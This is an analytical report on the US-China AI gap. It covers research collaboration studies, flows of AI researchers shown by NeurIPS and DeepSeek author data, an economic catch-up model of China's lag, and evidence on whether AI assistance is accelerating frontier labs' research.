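AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) carried out the most detailed study of joint work, *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, published in Scientific Reports in 2024. They analysed 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and measured its impact by its citations within two years.

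Joint papers have more authors and often come from better-known institutions, which would skew a simple comparison. The researchers therefore matched each joint paper with papers from the same year that had a similar number of authors and a last author at the same institution. For example, they would compare a five-author paper led from Tsinghua University in 2018 that had an American co-author with similar Tsinghua papers from that year that had no American co-author.

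Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers had more impact when they had American co-authors. American-led papers gained nothing from Chinese co-authors in the first decade but gained significantly in the last five years. The advantage remained when the researchers compared papers with the same last author, and when they counted citations over five years instead of two. It was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science.

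#### The problem of selection

Matching removes only the differences that the researchers measured. Scientists may save their most promising ideas for joint projects, or a promising idea may attract foreign co-authors. In either case, the joint paper would have done well without the partnership. Comparing papers by the same last author accounts for differences between laboratory heads, but not between one head's projects or junior co-authors.

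Joint papers may also attract citations because their authors know more people. AlShebli and colleagues tested for this by leaving out citations from the last author's own country. But an American-led paper could still gain citations from its Chinese co-author's colleagues at home, so the test only partly removes this effect.

Joint papers appeared more often at five leading AI conferences, which is harder to attribute to fame because reviewers there don't see the authors' names. But this comparison wasn't matched in the same way, so larger or stronger teams may explain the difference. The study supports the view that joint work is better on average, but it can't show how much worse the work would have been if the partners had worked apart. Its data also end before ChatGPT's release and cover a period when universities had a larger part in the most important advances.

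### Open papers and shared software

Most ideas pass between American and Chinese researchers without any partnership. AI researchers usually post their papers online, often with the code, before a conference accepts them. American export controls generally exempt published research and open-source software, so a student in Hangzhou can read the same papers and run the same code as one in California.

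Ideas have also spread faster. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found that, among papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach that number fell from 1,150 days in the early 2000s to about 700 in the early 2020s. It attributes much of this drop to online papers and shared code.

PyTorch is the best example of shared software. Facebook released it for free in 2017, and a foundation has managed it since 2022. A researcher describes a model in a program, and PyTorch calculates how to adjust each parameter and sends the arithmetic to the chips. This saves laboratories from writing and testing that software themselves. Huawei publishes an add-on that lets PyTorch programs run on its Ascend chips, so software developed in the United States also helps Chinese developers rely less on American chips.

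WIRED's figures suggest that Chinese researchers draw on Western work far more through published methods and openly available models than through formal cooperation. At NeurIPS in 2025, 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used the transformer and 106 relied on Meta's Llama models, compared with 141 papers written jointly with Americans. Alibaba's Qwen also appeared in 63 papers with American authors. Nearly all of this exchange would continue even if every joint project ended.

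### What each side gained

The claim that Western ties built China's AI industry is strongest for its early years, when Microsoft gave a generation of researchers experience of world-class work that Chinese companies could not yet offer. But *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that papers written with Americans made up less than 12 percent of its sample of Chinese AI papers. Since 2018, Chinese researchers have been first authors on more than three-quarters of those joint papers. The study concludes that China's growth came mainly from its own efforts.

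However, counting papers understates outside influence. If a researcher spends ten years at Microsoft and then publishes from a Chinese company, the later papers count as purely Chinese. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Western laboratories sped up China's start than the claim that they built the industry.

The benefits to Western companies are easier to document. Microsoft gained the residual network and speech research it could use in its products, and several hundred engineers accepted its offer to move abroad in 2024. American researchers also benefited from joint papers. In a tentative comparison of partner countries, AlShebli and colleagues found that American-led papers had the most impact when the partner was Chinese, while Chinese-led papers had more impact with partners from several other countries than with American ones. They suggest that the United States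 might lose more than China from a separation.

CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* supports the same conclusion for science as a whole. Without joint papers, China's partners would lose a larger share of their output than China would. This is partly because China publishes more papers in total, so the same number of joint papers makes up a smaller share of its output. The comparison also doesn't measure what either side learned.

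Joint research has probably become less useful for catching up with the frontier, because American companies now reveal less. In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the mixture of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, data, hardware and training compute. American professors usually can't pass on such details, because the companies don't share them with universities. Chinese developers still publish many of their methods, so open publication may now help American companies more than Chinese ones.

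### After the ties weakened

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications. They dated the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and described a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. China's lag on Epoch AI's index still fell sharply during 2024, although it lengthened somewhat in 2026. The fall in 2024 suggests that China did not depend heavily on joint research, since its progress should otherwise have slowed after the peak.

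This is good evidence that China no longer needs close institutional ties to stay within months of the frontier. It is weaker evidence about the past, because people keep what they learned after a tie ends. The effects of lost training and contacts might also take years to appear, and chips or the pace of American progress could explain the longer lag in 2026 equally well.

Some of the withdrawal may have helped Chinese developers. Microsoft offered to move senior engineers abroad to reduce its exposure to China. The Standard reports that many of those who declined left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

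## Where do China's AI researchers train and work?

In the 2010s most of China's best AI researchers left, usually for the United States. Most now stay in China, as did the engineers who turned down Microsoft's offer to move abroad. But few of the researchers who had already settled in America have gone back.

### Counting authors at one conference

The main datasets track people whose papers were accepted by the NeurIPS conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, randomly sampled these papers and looked up every author's career on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the samples contained 675 authors from 2019 and 867 from 2022. MacroPolo used the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American.

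Damien Ma and Binyi Yang extended the series to 2025 in Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covering more than 10,000 of that year's 25,677 authors. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the career histories came from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details.

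| Share of NeurIPS authors, % | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | 47 | 57 |
| First degree in the US | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Working in China | 11 | 28 | 41 |
| Working in the US | 59 | 42 | 34 |

The workplace figures for 2019 and 2022 come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, which takes them from MacroPolo's work. Ma and Yang put the 2022 shares at 27 percent for China and 46 percent for the United States. By either set of figures, China overtook the United States as a workplace between 2022 and 2025.

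MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for each year, so a change between 2019 and 2022 has a margin of about 10 points (√(7² + 7²)). China's shares rose by 17 and 18 points, well above that margin, but the two-point fall in American first degrees is within it.

The 2025 sample is large enough that chance would move its shares by only about a percentage point. But it isn't random, because it includes only authors with full career histories. China's lead would disappear if, among the 60 percent of authors left out, the share in the United States were about 4 percentage points higher than the share in China. That is possible if, for example, people at American companies fill in their profiles less carefully.

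The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States grew by about 60 percent from 2022 to 2025, even though their share of all authors fell. The number working in China more than tripled. These estimates apply Ma and Yang's shares to the number of accepted papers, which rose from 2,671 to 5,823, with about the same number of authors per paper.

Ma and Yang found that 69 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees work in China, up from 57 percent in 2022, and that 89 percent of those with American first degrees work in the United States. Combined with the shares in the table, these figures imply that over 95 percent of researchers in China took their first degree there, compared with only about a third of researchers in the United States who took theirs in that country.

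China has tried to recruit more foreigners with a visa for scientists and generous research grants, but has had little success so far, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). For every 30 researchers from China who worked in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way.

Ma and Yang give a ratio of 46 to 1 for 2022 and conclude that the flow has become less one-sided. Their comparison with the earlier ratio is weak. If that ratio comes from MacroPolo's sample of 867 authors, it is based on about three Americans in China, and one or two more would have changed it a lot.

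*The Economist* reported in March 2026 that, by its own count, 51 percent of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. 2025 was also the first year in which more papers had lead authors in China than in either America or Europe. Just 4 percent of the authors in 2019 were originally from Britain, according to China Banking News, and Oxford University has since dropped out of the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of leading institutions.

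### Most who settled in the United States have stayed

MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. Because the sample included only 100 people, the true rate of staying could be between about 79 and 92 percent. Older studies found similar rates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years.

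This seems to conflict with press accounts such as *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), which describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. Both can be true, because so many Chinese researchers work in America that even if a small percentage return, they make a noticeable group. MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS over the previous decade worked abroad, 85 percent of them in the United States.

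China's rising share therefore comes mainly from younger researchers who never left. A study that follows people already in America in 2019 cannot detect this, because it leaves out everyone who has since decided not to go. Sheehan and Zhuang themselves worry more about America's declining ability to attract new arrivals.

Few returned, but some of them became very influential. Of the ten who returned, two founded start-ups, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One founder was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, whose Kimi models have since come closest to the best American models. One person can have a large effect, so an average across the sample is not very informative.

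### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek lists everyone who contributed to its papers, so researchers can directly study the staff of a leading Chinese laboratory. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 people named on its first five papers. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford University think tank where they did the study, published an update in June 2026 that added two more papers.

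| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median number of citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Of the 49 authors with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only one year there. Nineteen had started in China, gone abroad and returned, and another 11 had started in the United States and ended up in China. These 30 are 15 percent of the authors with known affiliations. In the update, 70 percent of authors who had moved between countries had ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in America were no more likely to stay there.

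Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce world-class AI researchers without Western training, and that American universities are stepping stones for many of the others. The first conclusion is better supported than the second because of how the study identified people.

The career histories come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers whose software decides which papers belong to the same person. Many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in Latin letters, and the software can merge their records. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) is a user's report that OpenAlex had combined one paper's author with a biomedical researcher.

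The study's list of American affiliations for DeepSeek seems to have the same problem. It includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. A single paper by a namesake would appear as a one-year stay, the most common length in the data.

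Such mistakes make the team look more international than it is, so the share with purely Chinese careers may well be higher than 55 percent. But OpenAlex can also miss time abroad, because its career histories come only from publications. Someone who took a master's degree in America without publishing would appear never to have left China. The figures also include people who aren't researchers. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

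Even with these errors, American training clearly played a limited part at DeepSeek. Liang has deliberately recruited within China, and the company's R1 was only weeks behind OpenAI's o1. A Chinese laboratory evidently doesn't need many returnees to get close to the frontier.

### American laboratories depend on Chinese graduates

American developers rely more on people from China than Chinese developers do on people from America. In 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma and Yang report that the share among researchers working in the United States has since risen by four percentage points. By these counts, American institutions employ more researchers with Chinese first degrees than with American ones.

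The leading companies also depend on researchers from China, though to different degrees. Ma described this dependence in a Washington Post article in November 2026, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) summarised in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). *The Economist* found that 15 percent of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. A leaked list suggested that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China.

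The GPT-5 figure is much lower than the 42 percent for all American institutions. One reason may be that large model teams include many software engineers, product staff and others who don't write conference papers. Another is that universities, which supply many NeurIPS authors, have more foreign students than companies have foreign staff. The conference data probably overstate how much OpenAI depends on China, but losing 15 percent of the people behind a frontier model would still do serious harm.

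Kaiming He's career shows how the exchange can benefit the United States. He studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and led the work on residual networks at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind. American institutions have had much of the benefit of an early education that China paid for.

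### What a returning researcher can carry

Yang Zhilin completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years and had interned at Google and Meta. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Apple wanted to hire him, but he went back to China in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot. If he returned in 2019, he left before OpenAI had trained GPT-3, so he could not have brought home the methods behind any modern frontier model. He did have research training, a record of widely cited papers on language models, and contacts among leading researchers.

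Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, worked on AI agents at OpenAI, and moved in 2025 to Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist. His best-known work is ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, such as looking something up. He published it in 2022, so Tencent could have used it without hiring him.

A person in Yao's position can also bring knowledge that isn't in any paper, much of it about failures. If a laboratory has ten plausible ideas for improving its training and only one works, a newcomer who has seen all ten tried elsewhere can save it nine experiments without passing on any code. That is a substantial saving for a company short of chips. Experienced people also know how to divide up the work, which early results to trust and when to abandon a training run.

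Researchers who leave a company can't legally take its code, data or model weights, and much of the code would be of limited use on different chips. They also leave behind the colleagues who understood the parts of the process they didn't work on. A model such as GPT-5 has hundreds of contributors, and few know the whole process in detail.

This knowledge also goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, around the time Yao left. By late April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Knowing how OpenAI built GPT-5 would therefore have given a Chinese company an advantage over its domestic rivals for less than nine months. Yao may also have known about methods that OpenAI had not yet used in a released model, which would have stayed valuable for longer.

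In 2026, after Yao's move, Fortune still described Tencent as slightly behind its Chinese rivals, which suggests that one appointment has a limited effect. But it is too early to judge Yao by this, since a new chief scientist needs time to hire people and train a model from scratch.

### What changes the flow

#### American visas and security rules

From 2018 the US government proposed or introduced restrictions on Chinese students, and at one point discussed banning them altogether. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, which left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In June 2020 Donald Trump issued an order barring graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that the government associated with China's military. Ma called for its repeal in the Washington Post article.

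The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute economic espionage. It also investigated academics for failing to declare Chinese funding or posts. Many of the best-known cases against Chinese researchers in this period collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Several engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew.

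Hiring has become harder too. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main work permit for skilled foreigners. A large AI company could easily pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but the universities and young start-ups where many researchers begin their careers often could not.

#### Jobs and pay in China

Ten years ago, China had few places where a researcher could work at the frontier of AI. Ma now sees researchers being drawn to China as well as pushed to leave other countries, and says pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot is part of the draw, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them.

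Companies recruit young people early, partly to stop them from moving abroad for good, an analyst says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Talent Race* (2026). The article distinguishes demand for exceptional researchers from demand for graduates with basic AI skills. China has no shortage of graduates with basic skills. Its universities have added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*.

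#### Chinese limits on travel

Beijing has also made it harder for some people to leave. According to press reports in early 2025, officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports, partly out of concern about leaked secrets. Such limits make it harder for American companies to recruit senior Chinese staff, but they also have drawbacks for China. Staff who can't travel learn less from colleagues abroad, and a Chinese researcher in California may hesitate to go home if leaving again might be difficult.

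In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst at a Singapore research institute expects the restrictions on both sides to divide the workforce. He argues that elite researchers and founders may still be able to move, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. He says the practical knowledge that people pick up by working together, which he calls "the tacit layer," stops moving.

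#### Which of these matters most?

Ma and Yang say more people stayed in China because jobs there improved and American visa rules tightened. Their data can't separate the two effects, because both changes happened over the same years. Other countries offer a partial comparison. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the share of top researchers working outside their home country fell from 55 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022. Almost all Indian researchers went abroad in 2019. By 2022 a fifth stayed in India, even though no American security programme singled out Indians.

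Part of the change would therefore probably have happened without the measures aimed at China. The pandemic restricted travel everywhere in those years, and AI jobs were becoming more common in many countries. The further rise in China's retention of AI researchers by 2025 is harder to attribute to the pandemic. It is consistent with both the growth of Chinese AI companies and the effect of American policy.

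### Will more researchers close the gap?

Zegart and Johnston argue that China's supply of researchers challenges American leadership in a way that export controls and spending on computing can't address. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to ifeng.

A frontier model needs only hundreds of excellent people. DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3 and named 18 core contributors to R1. OpenAI listed 265 authors for o1. By 2024, China had enough good researchers for several such teams, so adding thousands more would do little to improve its best model unless they were better than those already there or made possible work that nobody was doing.

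The record of China's lag suggests that the number of researchers is not the main constraint. China's share of top researchers rose by about 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but its lag on Epoch AI's index grew again after shrinking sharply in 2024. The comparison is rough, because new researchers take years to reach their best work and the American frontier was speeding up.

#### Experience of very large training runs

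Some of the knowledge needed at the frontier comes only from running large training jobs, which requires having the chips. In a run on tens of thousands of chips, parts fail every day, and the software has to recover without losing much work. Prediction error can suddenly jump, and engineers must decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Settings that worked in a small trial may fail in a model a hundred times larger.

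Chinese teams have shown that they can manage training runs of moderate scale. DeepSeek reported that while training V3 it never had to go back to an earlier version and had no jump in error that it couldn't recover from. But that run used only about 2,000 chips, and the largest documented Chinese run of 2025 was tiny compared with Grok 4's. Few people in China can therefore have worked on runs of American scale unless they did so abroad.

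The shortage of chips has also left engineers at Chinese companies with less experience of using very large numbers of them in a single training run. If these companies obtained far more chips, their engineers would need time to learn how to do this. A handful of returnees from OpenAI, Google or Meta could shorten that period, and could matter more here than thousands of new graduates.

#### What conference papers miss

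All the NeurIPS counts are based on the assumption that the people who publish are the people who advance the field. That was reasonable in 2019, when Google and OpenAI published much of their best work, but it is less reasonable now. A researcher who leaves an American university for OpenAI and stops publishing is no longer counted, even though this is when their work starts to matter most to the frontier.

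The institutional ranking may already show this effect. Google ranked first in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Peking University's researchers are publishing more strong papers, but a company that withholds its best results would fall in the ranking even if its research had improved. Chinese developers still publish many of their methods, so the counts probably understate America's strength at the frontier more than China's.

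The ranking also gives every paper equal weight. MacroPolo divides the credit for each one among its authors, so a paper by one person at Tsinghua and one at Stanford gives each university half a point, whether it introduces a minor refinement or a widely adopted method. For 2022, MacroPolo looked separately at the roughly 2 percent of submissions that the conference selected for talks. The United States was still far ahead as a workplace for their authors, although China was catching up quickly among the other authors.

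The commentator Xi Chunying made a similar point to Chinese readers in 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), after charts of NeurIPS authors spread online as proof that China had overtaken the United States. Xi agreed that the charts showed a real trend in research, but did not think they measured a country's overall strength in AI, which also depends on chips, capital and companies.

The gap could still narrow if American companies slowed down because fewer Chinese researchers worked in the United States. If Chinese graduates stopped coming, most of those already there would stay, so the effect would build up over years as fewer young researchers replaced those who retired or left. American laboratories could recruit more from India, Europe and their own universities, but China now educates more than half of the researchers who publish at the field's leading conference.

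## Will the gap last?

China's future lag depends on how fast American laboratories improve their models, how fast Chinese developers improve theirs through their own research, and how fast Chinese developers absorb what the Americans already know. More researchers or chips will not end the lag if American laboratories keep advancing faster. A simple economic model shows how the three rates interact.

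### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, studied why new techniques take time to spread. They noted that better-educated farmers in the United States took up new methods sooner. In their model, a follower improves faster the further it is behind the best available technology, and education raises the speed at which it catches up. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, built on their own 1994 paper and gave the follower research of its own. Applied to AI, purely as an illustration, their equation is:

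dA/dt = rA + c(T − A)

- T is the leader's capability, which grows at rate g.
- A is the follower's capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it increases.
- r is the growth rate that the follower's own research produces.
- c is the catch-up rate, or how fast the follower absorbs what the leader already knows.

If g is greater than r, the follower's capability settles at a fixed share of the leader's:

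A/T → c / (c + g − r)

The leader's capability grows exponentially, so this share corresponds to a fixed lag, in years, of:

L = (1/g) × ln((c + g − r) / c)

Benhabib and Spiegel also tested a variant that multiplies the catch-up term by A/T, so that a follower far behind the leader finds copying harder and absorbs less. The table compares the two versions using invented annual rates. At g = 1, the leader's capability grows about 2.7-fold a year.

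| Case | g | r | c | Lag, months | Lag if distance hinders copying, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Weak ties | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.3 | Grows, ever more slowly |
| No ties | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | Grows by 3.6 a year | Grows by 3.6 a year |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 5.0 | Grows, eventually by 1.8 a year |
| Both double their pace | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
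| Equally fast research | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shrinks towards 0 | Shrinks towards 0 |

Ties with Western companies mainly affect c. In the basic version, any tie keeps the lag from growing without limit, because a follower that falls further behind has more to absorb. But ties alone never end the lag. Even a catch-up rate of 10, ten times the one in the table's first row, would leave the follower 11 days behind. The follower draws level only if its own research is as fast as the leader's. If it is faster, the follower moves ahead and has nothing left to copy, so the equation no longer applies.

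Cutting ties would take years to have its full effect, so a policy that works could look like a failure at first. If c fell from 1 to 0.3, the lag would grow from 3.1 months to 5.2 after one year and 6.5 after two, and would eventually approach 8.3.

In the model, the size of the lag also doesn't show how much ties matter. A follower with strong research and moderate ties (r = 0.7, c = 0.46) lags by six months, and so does one with weaker research and closer ties (r = 0.4, c = 0.92). If all ties ended, the first would fall behind by another 3.6 months each year and the second by 7.2.

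### How far the model applies to AI

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found that the data better fit the one in which a larger gap makes copying harder. They estimated that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States, and 22 of them fell further behind. By 1995, only four countries were still below that schooling threshold.

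A shortage of chips could hold back Chinese AI laboratories much as a lack of education would, though they don't lack education. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that a leader's technology may not suit a follower with a different mix of resources. For example, a training method that needs 100,000 chips is of little use to a company with 10,000. If that problem is serious, faster American progress could leave Chinese developers further and further behind, even if they keep their present ties with Western AI companies.

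Several things are missing from the model:

- Ties can raise r as well as c. Nvidia chips and doctorates from American universities help Chinese developers do their own research, so losing them would cost more than the equation implies.
- The leader learns from the follower. American laboratories employ Chinese graduates and can use methods that DeepSeek publishes, so cutting ties might lower g too.
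- The rates are constant, whereas AI that helps with AI research would make each side's pace depend on how good its models already are.
- Developers choose between copying and original research. Benhabib and Spiegel show that, in a simple version of their model, a follower should put all its researchers on copying while it is far behind and move them to original work once it gets close.

With the values in the table's first row, copying would be a better use of a researcher than original research only while the follower was below 59 percent of the leader's level. Chinese laboratories close to the frontier therefore have a reason to do more original research, which would raise r.

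### The case that the lag will last or widen

#### Compute compounds

More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, which lead to better models. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. American developers already have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, so each round of this cycle could put them further ahead.

Large training runs may also reveal improvements that small ones don't. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A laboratory that could do only the small run might reject the idea.

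The best objection is that a country's lead in performance grows only if its compute advantage grows as a ratio. Model performance tends to rise by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by ten, so a country that always has seven times as much compute as another keeps the same lead. Lambert suggests this relationship as one possible reason why open models have stayed much closer to the frontier than he and many other experts expected.

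Given this objection, today's ratio is not enough to predict a widening lag. But American companies earn and invest far more than Chinese ones, so the ratio may well grow, and the lag could still widen.

#### AI is speeding up AI research

A newer argument concerns AI systems that help to build their successors. It has three premises:

1. AI already does a substantial part of the research at the leading laboratories.
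2. This makes their models improve faster.
3. Chinese laboratories get less of this help, or get it later.

The first premise is well supported, at least at Anthropic. The company estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that its engineers' daily code output had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

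METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested the second premise. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

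Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. That lower figure may be more relevant to China, which is competing with all the leading American laboratories. In the basic catch-up model, raising g alone from 1 to 1.4 would lengthen the lag from 3.1 months to 4.5.

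A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a commentary by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates this in three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through more efficient methods. If each contributes half of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
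2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour × compute. With the same compute, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Sustaining the faster pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

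Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's result. Such self-reports can be unreliable, and the estimate would change a lot if compute mattered more than labour.

##### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic's acceleration may have a simpler cause. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still active in November 2026, points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that. Anthropic's progress changed in a similar way in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. In that case, one American company was catching up with another.

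Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It finds faster progress on three of four measures. On the fourth, models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on tasks like that, which suggests that some of the acceleration came from training models for particular kinds of work.

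The public has not seen most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published data alone therefore can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, although METR's conclusion may rest on stronger evidence.

##### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's data cover a different stage of development. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln q over the text's tokens, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

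Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' loss on test text from OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by 17 percent a year after it.

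AI assistance is only one possible cause of the sharp fall in loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. One of its executives described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The fall could therefore come from a backlog of ordinary human research, followed by larger training runs. If so, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

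The measurement has weaknesses too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test text is small. Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Most of the difference came from later training.

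Google DeepMind is a counterexample to Anthropic. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and investment. A month later its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect had grown quickly or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard.

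##### Does the help reach China?

The speed-up widens China's lag only if Chinese developers don't share in it. Judging by Anthropic's figures, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. A Chinese laboratory whose model was six months behind Claude in usefulness for research would therefore have had under 1 percent of its research led by that model in August.

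Chips add to China's disadvantage. A company needs a lot of compute to run thousands of AI researchers at once, and even more to carry out their experiments. American laboratories can also use their best models before anyone else. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. The gap between laboratories may therefore be growing faster than the gap between released models.

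The best objection to the idea that AI-assisted research will widen the gap permanently is that Chinese developers are only months behind, so they should soon get similar help from their own models. Some also use American models despite the bans. If both sides eventually doubled their pace, the lag in the basic catch-up model would fall from 3.1 months to 2.8. AI-assisted research would then widen the gap only temporarily, while the leader had the help and the follower did not.

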